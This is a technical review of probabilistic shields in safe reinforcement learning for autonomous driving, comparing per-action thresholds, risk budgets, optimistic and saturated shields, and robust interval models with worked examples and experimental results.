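The group's shield works on options, which are manoeuvres of several steps. Each option takes the learner to the next intersection in one of four directions. A neural network called a critic estimates the probability that the whole manoeuvre will stay safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by this estimate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes risky manoeuvres less likely but does not forbid them. For example, if the policy gives "left" and "up" a probability of 0.5 each, and the critic's safety estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, the shielded policy picks "left" nine times in ten.

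The table shows violations over a full training run of 500,000 steps. The results for the two penalty methods use settings the group selected after trying several. The group reported the shield's results as percentages relative to other methods, so the shield's counts in the table are estimates calculated from those percentages.

| Method | Large map | Smaller map |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 139, never reached the goal | 94 |
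| Lagrangian training | 773 | 77 |
| Option shield, critic learned during training | about 130 | about 15 to 20 |
| Option shield, critic trained beforehand | near zero | about 1 |

The fixed penalty's low count on the large map is misleading because the policy had not learned the task. The group tried six penalties from −0.1 to −1, and none produced a policy that reached the goal. The cause may be the same as in the left-turn study. Early in training, the learner rarely finds the distant goal but often runs into a pedestrian or the military zone, so even a small penalty can make attempting the task seem worse than staying away from the hazards.

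Lagrangian training had a similar problem on the large map. With a slowly changing multiplier, the policy reached the goal but committed more than 800 violations. A faster-changing multiplier and a strict limit reduced violations to just over 200, but the policy no longer reached the goal.

A one-step shield, which checked only the next action, had few violations on the large map but never reached the goal. On the smaller map, the option shield with a critic learned during training had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield. Checking only one step is dangerous there because, with inertia, an action that is safe in itself can leave no room to stop.

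The critic is learned, so the option shield offers no model-checking guarantee. Ascari and colleagues proved that repeated updates can compute an option's true safety probability when the transition probabilities are known. The critic only approximates that probability from experience, with no bound on its error. Training it beforehand also requires experience, and gathering that experience may involve safety violations. The experiment used exact safety rules and sensor readings, and the group named realistic driving simulators as a next step.

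### Results from more realistic driving simulators

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported that no earlier work had jointly compared masks that adapt to the car's current state in a realistic driving simulator. Several tests of driving shields have appeared since, but most of the shields apply rules about distance or braking rather than computing crash probabilities from a traffic model.

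Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, tested several methods on a motorway in CARLA. One used Q-learning with a crash penalty, another used Lagrangian training, and a third checked actions in order of Q value and took the first that kept a safe distance. The table shows the share of test episodes without a collision.

| Task | Crash penalty | Lagrangian | Safe-action check |
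|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane driving | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% |

The safe-action check was the most reliable of the three methods, while the better of the two penalty methods varied by task. However, a policy that crashes in more than nine out of ten episodes of two-lane driving is barely trained, so the first row is weak evidence of how a well-tuned penalty would perform. All the methods received exact positions from the simulator.

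The group's own method combines a distance check with several specialised networks. It had no collisions in normal multi-lane traffic, but it crashed in 13.4% of episodes when nearby cars sometimes forced their way into its lane.

Shielding did much worse in a second test in CARLA. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method. They reported a collision rate of 0.262 for plain PPO, 0.267 with a shield, 0.233 with Lagrangian training and 0.143 with their own method. Their method expresses traffic rules in linear temporal logic and turns each violation into a cost for Lagrangian training. It uses the same kind of formula as a model checker but computes no probabilities in advance.

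These differences are hard to interpret because each method had only three training runs of 100,000 steps, and the results varied widely between runs. The policies also drove poorly. The shielded one completed about 7% of its route on average, and the best one completed 24%. Still, the test shows that adding a component called a shield is not enough to make a policy safe.

In two studies of motorway manoeuvres, cars that used a shield rarely collided. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) replaced a penalty for risky manoeuvres with a shield that checks the time to collision in front and behind. Collisions fell to 0.0–0.1%, and the car joined the platoon in 91.6–97.1% of attempts. It abandoned most of the attempts that would otherwise have ended in a collision. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging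 in Dense Traffic* (2025) combined a shield with cost limits. Its method still had two collisions in 400 runs in medium traffic, fewer than the methods it was compared with.

The clearest evidence on how far ahead a shield must look comes from Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They simulated 16 cars on a real roundabout layout and 12 at a real intersection, all driven by one learned policy. They first trained policies without a shield, using three safety rewards. The table gives collisions per kilometre, including contact with the edge of the lane.

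| Safety reward | Map used in training | New map |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a short time to collision or for nearing the lane edge | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| Penalty based on the next step | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Penalty if the cars could no longer brake safely to a stop | 0.05 | 0.59 |

A better penalty made a large difference on the familiar map, but every policy had collisions on the new one. The group then added different shields, without further training, to ten deliberately unsafe policies that averaged 1.39 collisions per kilometre. Five shields that checked only one step ahead still allowed between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per kilometre. Each of these collisions followed a moment when no available action met the shield's condition. Six shields that checked whether the cars could still brake to a stop allowed no collisions on either map. Traffic also flowed faster with these six, because fewer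 cars crashed before reaching their exits.

Four of these six shields kept their worst-case safety guarantee in all 60 of their test runs. The other two lost it in 14 and 4 runs, respectively, but no collisions followed. The guarantee assumes that all the cars cooperate and share their positions and routes without delay, which human drivers do not do.

Xu and colleagues also tested how policies perform when the shield is removed after training. They trained the unsafe policies further with the shield on and deducted reward in proportion to how much the shield changed each action. Without the shield, the policies had 0.89 collisions per kilometre before this training and 0.04 after it. In Krasowski and colleagues' 2020 motorway study, policies trained with a shield crashed in about a quarter of scenes without it. The two studies differ in many ways, but the deduction probably helps because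 it trains the policy to choose actions that the shield would change less.

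## Does limiting the risk of each action limit the risk of the whole trip?

Bouton and colleagues wrote that the trained policy "is guaranteed to satisfy the LTL formula with a user-defined confidence level". With their threshold of 0.9999, this guarantee would require the car to complete the turn without a crash in at least 9,999 trips out of 10,000. But the shield checks one action at a time, and a trip can contain many small risks that each pass the check.

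### How small risks add up

In the turn example, the shield allows edging forward, which has a best-case success probability of 0.99995. If the car survives, the road is still blocked and the state is the same as before, so the shield allows the move again. A car that edges forward 100 times crashes with probability

1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005

or 0.5%, which is fifty times the limit. Three moves are already enough to exceed the limit, and a car that edges forward for ever is certain to crash.

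Less extreme behaviour can break the limit too. Suppose the car picks at random between waiting and edging forward, and the shield approves both actions at every step. If the road clears with probability 0.1 at each step and the car crashes with probability 0.000025, the car crashes before the road clears in about 1 trip in 4,000, which is two and a half times the limit. Bouton and colleagues' random policy also picked at random among its acceptable actions, and they expected it to satisfy the requirement.

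A policy trained on the rewards in the turn example would not edge forward, because each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward and the move gains nothing. The car then stays within the limit because of the reward, but the guarantee was supposed to hold for any reward. A bonus for moving, like the small one in the Tartu reward, could make edging forward more attractive than waiting.

The other half of the requirement, reaching the goal, has a similar gap. In the example, the car's only action on a clear road is to turn. If it could also wait there, waiting would have a best-case success probability of 1, since the car could still turn safely later. The shield would then let the car wait at every step, and a car that always waited would never complete the turn. Its actual probability of satisfying "no collision until the goal" would be 0, even though each of its actions had a best-case probability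 of 1.

Both gaps have the same cause. Each check uses the best-case success probability, which assumes that the car takes the safest actions from the next step onwards, but nothing makes the trained policy do so. If the car survives, the next check makes the same assumption again and does not count the risk already taken.

The turn example is an illustration, not a published finding about Bouton and colleagues' car. The published criticism is of the δ-shield, which also assumes that the safest actions will follow each choice. Jansen and colleagues themselves acknowledged in 2020 that "a sequence of bad choices" could break the safety requirement with high probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated the criticism in 2025.

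As one remedy, Jansen and colleagues considered assuming the most dangerous later actions instead of the safest. They warned that such a shield might leave the car with no allowed action, as happens in the turn example. After waiting, the worst the car can do is edge forward until it crashes, so waiting has a risk of 0.8 and edging forward a risk of 1. Turning into the blocked road has the lowest risk, 0.01, because no decisions follow it. None of the three actions meets a limit of 0.0001.

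### What limits the risk of the whole trip?

The numbers from the model checker do give a limit for the whole trip if the risks are added up. Let V(s) be the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve from state s, with V = 1 after a crash. The extra risk of an action is the amount by which it raises this minimum on average:

e(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − V(s)

The safest action has an extra risk of zero. At the blocked road, the extra risk is 0 for waiting, 0.00005 for edging forward and 0.01 for turning. The bound follows in three steps:

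1. By definition, if the car takes action a in state s, the average of V at the next step is V(s) + e(s, a).
2. Repeating this for n steps, the average of V over all possible trips is V(s₀), the minimum at the start, plus the expected total of the extra risks taken along the way.
3. V is 1 for every trip that has crashed and at least 0 for every other trip. The probability of having crashed is therefore no higher than the average of V.

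This holds for any number of steps, so

crash probability ≤ V(s₀) + expected sum of e(s, a) over the trip

The two sides are equal. V is the lowest crash probability achievable from wherever the car is, so its average cannot exceed the crash probability of the car's policy. The random car in the turn example edges forward about five times per trip, and 5 × 0.00005 gives the same 0.00025 as before.

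When the threshold λ applies to each action, each action can add up to 1 − λ to the crash risk, so the guaranteed limit for the whole trip grows with the number of actions. In Bouton and colleagues' test with one other car, the constrained policy took 22.44 steps on average. Ignoring grid errors, checking each action against 0.9999 guarantees a crash probability of at most about 0.0023 for a trip of that length, or 23 crashes in 10,000 trips instead of 1. The car had no crashes in 10,000 runs, so it almost certainly took much smaller risks than the shield allowed.

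The bound limits the risk of crashing but doesn't ensure that the car makes progress. A car that always waits never crashes, so its total extra risk is correctly zero. The reward or a separate rule has to make it turn.

The simplest way to use the bound is to choose thresholds that add up to the limit for the trip. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step its own threshold, for example the limit divided by the number of steps in an episode. If an action fails the check, a backup policy trained only for safety takes over. For episodes with no fixed end, the thresholds can shrink at each step so that their sum stays within the limit.

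Equal thresholds can be stricter than necessary. With a limit of 0.0001 for the whole trip and trips of up to 100 steps, each action may carry a risk of only 0.000001. The car could then never edge forward, although the limit for the trip allows two such moves.

### Can a shield allow every safe policy?

A less restrictive shield would keep track of the risks the car has already taken. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with two decisions, each between a move with no immediate risk and a move with a 10% risk. An unavoidable 10% risk follows. Suppose the limit for the whole sequence is 20%. Taking one of the optional risks gives a total of 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both gives 27.1%. The shield should therefore allow the second optional risk only if the agent avoided the first. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 has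 no memory and allows both.

Memory solves this example, but Heck and colleagues proved that it cannot solve the problem in general. Their proof uses a five-state MDP, which can be described as a start, a left junction, a right junction, a safe ending and a crash. From the start, the car reaches each junction with probability 0.5. At either junction, it can choose a safe action or one that always causes a crash. The limit on the crash probability is 0.5.

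A policy that crashes only at the left junction meets this limit, and so does one that crashes only at the right junction. A policy that crashes at both has a crash probability of 1. Now suppose the car is at the left junction and chooses to crash:

- If the shield blocks the choice, it interferes with the policy that crashes only on the left, which is within the limit.
- If the shield allows the choice, it must block a crash at the right junction, because otherwise a policy could crash at both. It then interferes with the policy that crashes only on the right.

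No shield can therefore keep every policy within the limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged. The group proved that such an MDP exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.0001, for example, the car could reach each of the two junctions with probability 0.0001 and otherwise finish safely. A policy that always crashes at one junction but not the other would be exactly at the limit, while a policy that always crashes at both would have a crash probability of 0.0002, twice the limit.

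A probability limit applies to all the trips that might have happened, but a shield has information about only one of them. At the left junction, it has no information about what the policy would have done at the right one. The missing information doesn't matter if the limit is zero, because caution at one junction can't make up for any risk at the other. A classical shield, which permits only actions that keep the crash probability as low as possible, then achieves both aims.

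### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield cannot fully satisfy both properties, so Heck and colleagues designed some shields that only partly satisfy one of them. Two of these shields are based on opposite assumptions about the trips that did not happen.

The optimistic shield assumes that the car would have been as safe as possible on every other path. It adds up the extra risks along the current path, weighting each by the probability of reaching that point. When a choice would push the total above the limit minus V(s₀), the shield allows only the safest actions. It never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, because the total for one path is only part of the sum over all paths.

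The optimistic shield does not guarantee the limit, since the other paths may carry risks too. At the two junctions, it allows the crash on both sides. In the turn example, it stops a car after two moves if the car only edges forward, but it never stops the car that picks at random. That car's first decision adds half of 0.00005 to the shield's total. Each later decision adds at most half as much as the one before, because the car had at most an even chance of taking that path. The total therefore stays below 0.00005, half the limit, although the car's true crash probability is 0.00025.

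The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every other path. It permits a risk only after the car has been safe for so long that even this worst case is within the limit. The shield guarantees that the car stays within the limit, but it is very strict. In the turn example, it lets the car edge forward only if the road is still blocked after 42 waits in a row. The chance of the road staying blocked that long is less than 0.0001, so the car could then crash deliberately without breaking the limit.

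A shield is saturated if it guarantees the limit but would lose that guarantee by allowing any more policies. At the two junctions, one saturated shield allows the crash only on the left and another only on the right. A third allows it with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. None of these is best for every policy. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof gives no general method for computing one.

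Instead, the procedure approaches a saturated shield gradually. It starts with the classical shield and goes through a list of choices that an agent has made, each stored with the full history that led to it. It adds a choice to the allowed set if even the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would permit stays within the limit. The offline version works from an existing log, and the online version adds the choices from each episode after it ends.

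The order of the list matters because an early choice of little value can use up risk that a later, more useful one needs. The timing matters too, because if the shield added choices during an episode, it would allow the crash at the left junction on one trip and the crash at the right junction on another, starting from the same safe shield each time. The policy as a whole would then have a crash probability of 1.

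### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a power-management problem, two drone delivery maps and a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. They also tested the original δ-shield and an additive variant, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk instead of the ratio. When the safest action has no risk, the additive variant works like Bouton and colleagues' absolute threshold.

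The table shows results for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. Each entry gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state, followed in brackets by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Problem | Limit | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.000 (2%) | 0.000 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) | 0.100 (20%) |
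| Power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0.000 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.010 (79%) | 0.010 (79%) |
| Small drone map | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.000 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Large drone map | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.000 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) | 0.200 (74%) |

In the power-management problem, the additive δ-shield allowed every choice, and the agent reached an unsafe state with probability 0.479, nearly 48 times the limit. This is the closest published example to the car that keeps edging forward. On the large drone map, the same kind of shield stayed within the limit and allowed more choices than the new shields. It can work well, but its setting is hard to tune and does not guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit.

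The original δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical shield in these tests, because a risk-free policy existed in all four problems. The pessimistic shield was about as strict. The optimistic shield sometimes allowed far more risk than the limit. On the large drone map, with a limit of 0.01, an agent that chose actions at random reached an unsafe state with probability 0.785.

The new shields were fast enough for driving decisions. On one processor core, the online version handled between 700 and 1,800 choices per second, including the time to run the simulation. The classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900. Longer episodes slowed the online version because the histories grew. With episodes of 200 steps, a choice still took less than 4 milliseconds on average, while the Tartu policies make a decision every 100 milliseconds.

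The offline and online shields used between 40 and 432 megabytes of extra memory, and the classical shield used at most 11. A version that ignores history used 27 megabytes on the power-management problem, where the offline shield needed 391, but it allowed only 24% of choices on the small drone map instead of 66%.

The models ranged from 15 to about 87,000 states, so the largest was roughly half the size of Bouton and colleagues' model with one other car. Real roads would also be harder because the offline and online shields learn to permit a risky choice only after a particular history, and two trips in traffic almost never have the same history. A driving version would have to group similar histories. In most problems, the offline shield came close to its final share of allowed choices after 40,000 steps of experience, but those problems were small enough for the same situations to recur.

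### Giving the car a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took a different approach in 2025. Their shield adds a number q to the state, which is the risk budget, the crash probability still allowed for the rest of the trip. Whenever the policy picks an action, it also decides how to divide the budget among the states that might follow. If b(s′) is the budget that the car will have in state s′, the division must satisfy two conditions:

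- Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · b(s′) ≤ q. On average, the new budgets are no larger than the current one.
- b(s′) ≥ β(s′), where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest crash probability achievable from s′. Every state receives enough budget for the safest way of continuing.

A crash state needs a budget of 1, so an action that might cause a crash uses budget in proportion to its risk. If the policy chooses randomly among several actions, the first condition applies to the average over those actions.

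In the turn example, the car starts at the blocked road with a budget of 0.0001. It can edge forward if

0.00005 × 1 + 0.99995 × b ≤ 0.0001

where b is the budget it will have if it survives. The largest possible b is just over 0.00005, which is enough for one more move. After that move, the budget is about 0.0000000025, and edging forward again would need at least 0.00005. The shield therefore permits two moves and then none.

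Waiting can increase the budget. If the road clears, the car can turn without risk, so the policy can assign the whole budget to the case in which the road stays blocked. This case has a probability of 0.8, so its budget can be 0.0001/0.8 = 0.000125. If the road is still blocked after two waits, the budget can reach 0.000156, enough for three moves. The whole-trip limit still holds because only 64% of trips get to that point.

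Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that any policy that follows these rules and bases its choices on the current state and budget has a crash probability no higher than its starting budget. The proof is an induction on the number of steps:

1. With no steps left, a car that has not crashed has a crash probability of zero, which is within any budget.
2. Suppose that, from every state, the probability of a crash within n steps is no higher than the budget there.
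3. The probability of a crash within n + 1 steps is the average of these probabilities over the possible next states. It is therefore no higher than the average of the next budgets, which is at most the current budget.

The result holds for every n, so it applies to trips of any length. It also holds throughout training, because the argument does not depend on how good the policy is. Unlike Bouton and colleagues' separate checks, the budget accounts for past risks.

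According to a second theorem, if β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best of all policies that meet the limit, including those with memory. If β is slightly too high, the loss in reward shrinks to zero as the error does, provided some policy has a crash probability strictly below the limit. Otherwise, even a tiny overestimate could make the shield rule out the only policies that meet the limit.

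Both theorems assume a finite MDP with known probabilities for everything that affects safety. The upper bound β must also leave at least one permitted action in every state and must not exceed the limit at the start. Interval iteration can supply such a bound. Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli also worked with others on *ProSh* (2025), which adapts risk budgets to unknown models.

The method is consistent with Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem because the policy gives the shield more information. In the example with two junctions, the policy must divide its budget of 0.5 before it knows which junction it will reach. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. A suitable division exists for every safe policy and for no unsafe one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves both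 properties for a version that also allows for uncertainty in the probabilities. The drawback is that the policy has to learn to manage a budget, whereas Heck and colleagues' shields work with any policy that only chooses actions.

### Is a limit on the average trip enough?

A budget for the whole trip still permits large risks on rare occasions. The car at the blocked road may use its entire budget on the mixture that solves the constrained problem in Lagrangian training, turning immediately in one trip out of 100 and waiting in the other 99. A car that always waits first can still turn into the blocked road, because if the road is still blocked after 21 waits, the car's budget may exceed the 0.01 that this turn requires.

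This behaviour is more likely under the second theorem, because the policy is trained to maximise reward within the limit and turning early saves time. A designer who considers it unacceptable could combine the budget with a threshold for each action. In the turn example, the threshold would rule out turning into the blocked road, and the budget would stop the car from edging forward too often. The car could always wait, so it would never run out of permitted actions. It would earn slightly less reward than with the budget alone.

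The budget also makes learning harder. It adds a continuous number to the state, and each action includes a budget for every possible next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warned that training might take longer, and in their experiments it usually took slightly longer than training without a shield. The difference was largest in two problems where the agent had to reach the far side of a lava field. At each step it moved in a random direction with probability 0.04, and its probability of falling into the lava was limited to 0.01. Without a shield, the agent quickly settled on the shortest route, which was too dangerous. The shielded agent had to find a longer one, but still earned almost the full reward.

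Episodes in the lava problems lasted up to 600 steps. A shield that only kept each action's risk below 0.01 would guarantee nothing over that many steps, because the permitted risks could add up to 6. The budget shield kept the policy within the same limit even in the largest test, a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

The budget shield's advantage over Lagrangian training and constrained policy optimisation may be partly due to these strict limits. The group also ran tests with the limit raised to 0.5 and reported results for two problems. In both, constrained policy optimisation found the best policy and roughly respected the limit, but it learned much more slowly than the shielded policy. Lagrangian training still failed to converge in either. None of the experiments involved driving, where the policy would have to manage its budget among many other road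 users and in a far larger state space.

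## What happens to the guarantee when the traffic model is wrong?

The limit of 1 crash in 10,000 turns applies to the traffic model. It holds on a real street only if the model matches the street or overstates its danger. In their original 2019 study, Bouton and colleagues wrote that the model must be "conservative" for the result to hold in the real world, but they gave no test for whether a model is conservative.

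### What does the computed number take for granted?

The best-case success probability of a left turn depends on assumptions about how other people behave, how fine the grid is, what the sensors report and who is present. An error in any of these assumptions can make the probability too high or too low.

| Assumption | The number is too high if | The number is too low if |
|---|---|---|
| Others behave as the model says | Real drivers give way less often or change speed more sharply | Real drivers are more careful |
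| Grid points represent the positions between them | A danger lies between grid points | The grid blurs a car's movement, so a car that would pass clear may seem to be in the way |
| The sensors are exact | The sensors miss somebody | The sensors report a car that isn't there |
| At most one car and one pedestrian are present, and new ones arrive at a fixed rate | More or faster road users arrive | Fewer arrive |

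If a wrong traffic model makes the estimated probability of staying safe too high, the shield may allow actions that it should block. If the estimate is too low, the car may wait for no good reason.

Some errors in the traffic model affect the guarantee much more than others. In the turn example, the road clears with probability 0.2 per step. If the real probability were 0.02, the car would wait ten times as long on average, but waiting would still have a success probability of 1. But if the crash probability for edging forward were 0.0002 instead of 0.00005, the true success probability would be 0.9998, and the shield would be approving an unacceptable action.

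The cautious assumption about another car's speed depends on the manoeuvre, so it isn't always obvious. Assuming that everyone drives fast is cautious when the learning car turns in front of an oncoming car, because the danger is that the other car is faster than expected. The same assumption is unsafe when the learning car turns just behind the other car, which may be slower than expected and still be in the way.

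In the 2019 model, new cars and pedestrians appear more often than at most junctions, which is a cautious assumption. But two other assumptions are optimistic. New cars arrive at no more than 8 m/s (29 km/h), and the learning car always knows which route the other car will take. The model therefore excludes a driver who arrives at 50 km/h, or who signals right and then goes straight on.

The grid makes movement imprecise as well as position. Suppose a car travels at 6 m/s and the model has time steps of 0.1 seconds and grid points 2 metres apart. The car covers 0.6 metres per step, too little to reach the next grid point. A common solution is to move it a full 2 metres with probability 0.3 at each step and otherwise leave it in place. The average speed is then correct, but there is a 3% chance that the modelled car hasn't moved at all after one second, which is a large error when the limit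 on crash probability is 0.01%.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a probabilistic shield for automated valet parking in a driving simulator. The shield's traffic model includes extra uncertainty in its transitions to allow for discretisation errors. The model must also be small enough to check, which limits how finely it can represent the car and the pedestrians.

### What if the car is unsure what is there?

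In their follow-up study, Bouton and colleagues added sensor noise and hidden road users, but they still computed the success probabilities for a car that can see everything. To use these numbers, the car needs a belief, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state s that it might be in. The value of an action is then an average over those states:

value(b, a) = Σ b(s) · value(s, a)

This is called the QMDP approximation. Each value(s, a) assumes that the car will choose the best later actions for state s, which requires knowing that it is in s. Averaging these values therefore treats the uncertainty as if it will vanish after one step.

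Suppose a hidden car is approaching and is equally likely to be fast or slow. Once in the junction, the learning car must brake if the other car is fast and accelerate if it is slow. Entering the junction has a calculated success probability of 1 in either case, because the calculation assumes the right response, so the average is also 1. But if the learning car still can't tell the other car's speed after entering, it has to guess, and its true chance of success is one half.

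If the belief and the traffic model are correct, this approximation can overestimate the chance of success but never underestimate it, because knowing more never makes the best plan worse. The group acknowledged the overestimate and noted that a car using this average will never act just to get a better view, but they argued that its view improves anyway as it moves towards its goal. That argument is reasonable for efficiency, but it doesn't limit the error in the success probability. The shielded cars had no collisions in the group's simulations, which suggests the error was small there.

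The belief can also be wrong. The follow-up represents it with the predictions of five neural networks. If a hidden car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a particular place, probably none of the five predictions will show it there. But with a threshold of 0.9999, whether an action is acceptable can depend on a possibility that rare.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to replace a single estimate of the state with a set of possible states. The method uses data to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The intended guarantee for each action still assumes perfect perception from the next step onwards.

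### Do separate guarantees add up?

The follow-up's minimum rule for crowded junctions takes the lowest success probability among all pairs of one car and one pedestrian, but this does not guarantee that probability for all road users together. Suppose there are ten road users, and an action has a success probability of 0.99995 with respect to each. The lowest value is 0.99995, so the shield allows the action. But the ten risks of 0.00005 can add up to 0.0005, which is five times the permitted risk, so the guaranteed joint success probability is only 0.9995.

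Even a guarantee of 0.9995 requires a single plan that achieves 0.99995 against each of the ten road users. Separate calculations for each road user cannot ensure that such a plan exists, because the best way to avoid one may conflict with the best way to avoid another.

A designer could make the rule stricter by dividing the permitted risk among the road users. With ten road users, each success probability would have to be at least 0.99999. This solves the problem of adding up risks, but not that of conflicting plans.

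Bouton and colleagues warned of the opposite error, that the minimum rule could be too cautious in crowds. A calculation for one car and one pedestrian ignores anyone else who might hold up that car, such as a second pedestrian crossing in front of it. They suggested modelling more road users together, but each extra one multiplies the number of states. Even with the minimum rule, choosing an action took longer than the 0.1-second time step once there were more than seven cars and one pedestrian. To address this, they proposed longer steps or parallel computation.

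### How does a robust MDP handle uncertain probabilities?

An ordinary MDP needs an exact probability for every transition. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call this requirement "often prohibitive in practice". A robust MDP needs only a set of possible values, such as an interval for each probability. It can be seen as a game in which the car chooses actions and an opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst probabilities in the set. The value iteration update gains a minimum:

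P_{k+1}(s, a) = min Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P_k(s′, a′)

The minimum is over all the probabilities that the intervals permit. It is easy to find:

1. Give every possible next state the lowest probability in its interval.
2. Distribute the remaining probability, starting with the state that has the lowest chance of success. Fill each state up to the top of its interval before moving to the next.

In the turn example, suppose the crash probability for edging forward is known only to lie between 0 and 0.0002. The original figure of 0.00005 is within this interval, but the shield must now use the worst case, 0.0002. The success probability is then 0.9998, which makes the action unacceptable.

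Uncertainty about how likely the road is to clear does less harm. If the probability is between 0.1 and 0.3 per step, the worst case is 0.1, and waiting still succeeds with probability 1. But if the interval includes 0, the road stays blocked forever in the worst case. Turning into the blocked road then gives the best chance of completing the turn, 0.99, and no action is acceptable. So the designer still has to know which transitions are possible.

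Many algorithms take the worst case separately for each state and action. This relies on an assumption called rectangularity, which can be too pessimistic. Suppose the car must cross two lanes. If local drivers are fast, crossing the near lane has a risk of 0.00008 and crossing the far lane has none. If they are slow, the risks are swapped. The total risk is 0.00008 either way, which is within the limit. An algorithm that takes the worst case separately for each lane assumes fast drivers in the near lane and slow drivers in the far one, so it calculates a total of 0.00016. The shield then blocks the crossing, which delays the car but doesn't make it less safe.

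### Where do the intervals come from?

In their 2026 paper on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn the intervals from a simulator by trying each action in each state many times and counting the outcomes. They then use a standard statistical method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to turn each count into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence.

Suppose the car edges forward 18,400 times without a crash. The 95% interval for the crash probability runs from 0 to about 0.0002, so a robust shield forbids the action. Now suppose it edges forward 160,000 times and crashes eight times, as expected if the true probability is 0.00005. The interval is then about 0.00002 to 0.000099, and the shield allows the action. The car would therefore crash about eight times before the data showed that edging forward is acceptable, which is harmless in a simulator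 but not on a street.

To be 95% confident that all the intervals are right at once, the group divides the 5% chance of error among all the transitions in the model. The number of tries needed for each action then grows only slowly with the size of the model. For an action that never causes a crash, considered alone, showing that the risk is below 0.0001 takes about 37,000 tries. In the joint model of the learning car, another car and a pedestrian, which has roughly 840 million transitions, it would take about 240,000 tries for each such action.

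But each of four actions in each of 23 million states would need that many tries, which comes to more than 20 trillion in total. In practice, a designer would have to assume that many situations share the same probabilities, for example that drivers give way equally often at every junction. The data were meant to replace modelling assumptions of this kind.

Sampling alone cannot prove that an event is impossible. The group therefore assumes either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. In the second case, sampling can stop when the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 minus that minimum, because any other outcome would have a probability below the minimum.

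The shield built from these intervals uses a risk budget that must be sufficient even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. The group proved that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that follows the shield meets the safety limit, both during training and afterwards. If the intervals have 95% confidence, so does the guarantee. The other 5% allows for misleading samples. It is not the probability of a crash, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the policy would be if the samples were misleading.

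The group tested the method on two versions each of Pac-Man, a grid world with bombs, and a media-streaming task in which the agent manages a data buffer. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level in the tests. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often failed to meet that level with small or medium samples, although it often earned a high reward.

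The robust shields earned less reward when data were scarce. In a version of Pac-Man where moves sometimes go wrong, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the reward came close to that of a shield given the exact probabilities. The safety figures come from only 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, which is too few to check the strictest limit, a violation probability of 1 in 100. For that limit, the proof is better evidence than the experiment.

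*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to sensor errors. A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives only imperfect observations of the state. The paper uses data to learn a set of possible perception errors and their probabilities. If the true probabilities are in this set, any action the shield allows is safe with at least a chosen probability. A second probability is the chance that the set contains the true values. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps.

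### Can the shield loosen as data accumulate?

Sampling every action in every state requires a simulator that can start from any situation. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead use data from ordinary training episodes. They assume the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. Every 1,000 episodes, their algorithm updates the probability intervals and computes a new shield. As the intervals narrow, the worst case usually becomes less severe and the shield can allow more actions.

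A robust shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one that has rarely been tried, so it may block both. The learner then never gathers the data that would show the rarely tried action to be safe and improve the shield. One option is an optimistic shield, which uses the most favorable probability in each interval. If the risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

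The group's other solution is to let the learner ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick at random from all the actions, including forbidden ones. This produces the missing data but removes the shield's protection in those steps. In the turn example, one decision in 60 would be a random turn into the blocked road, so a car that otherwise waited would crash about once in 6,000 decisions.

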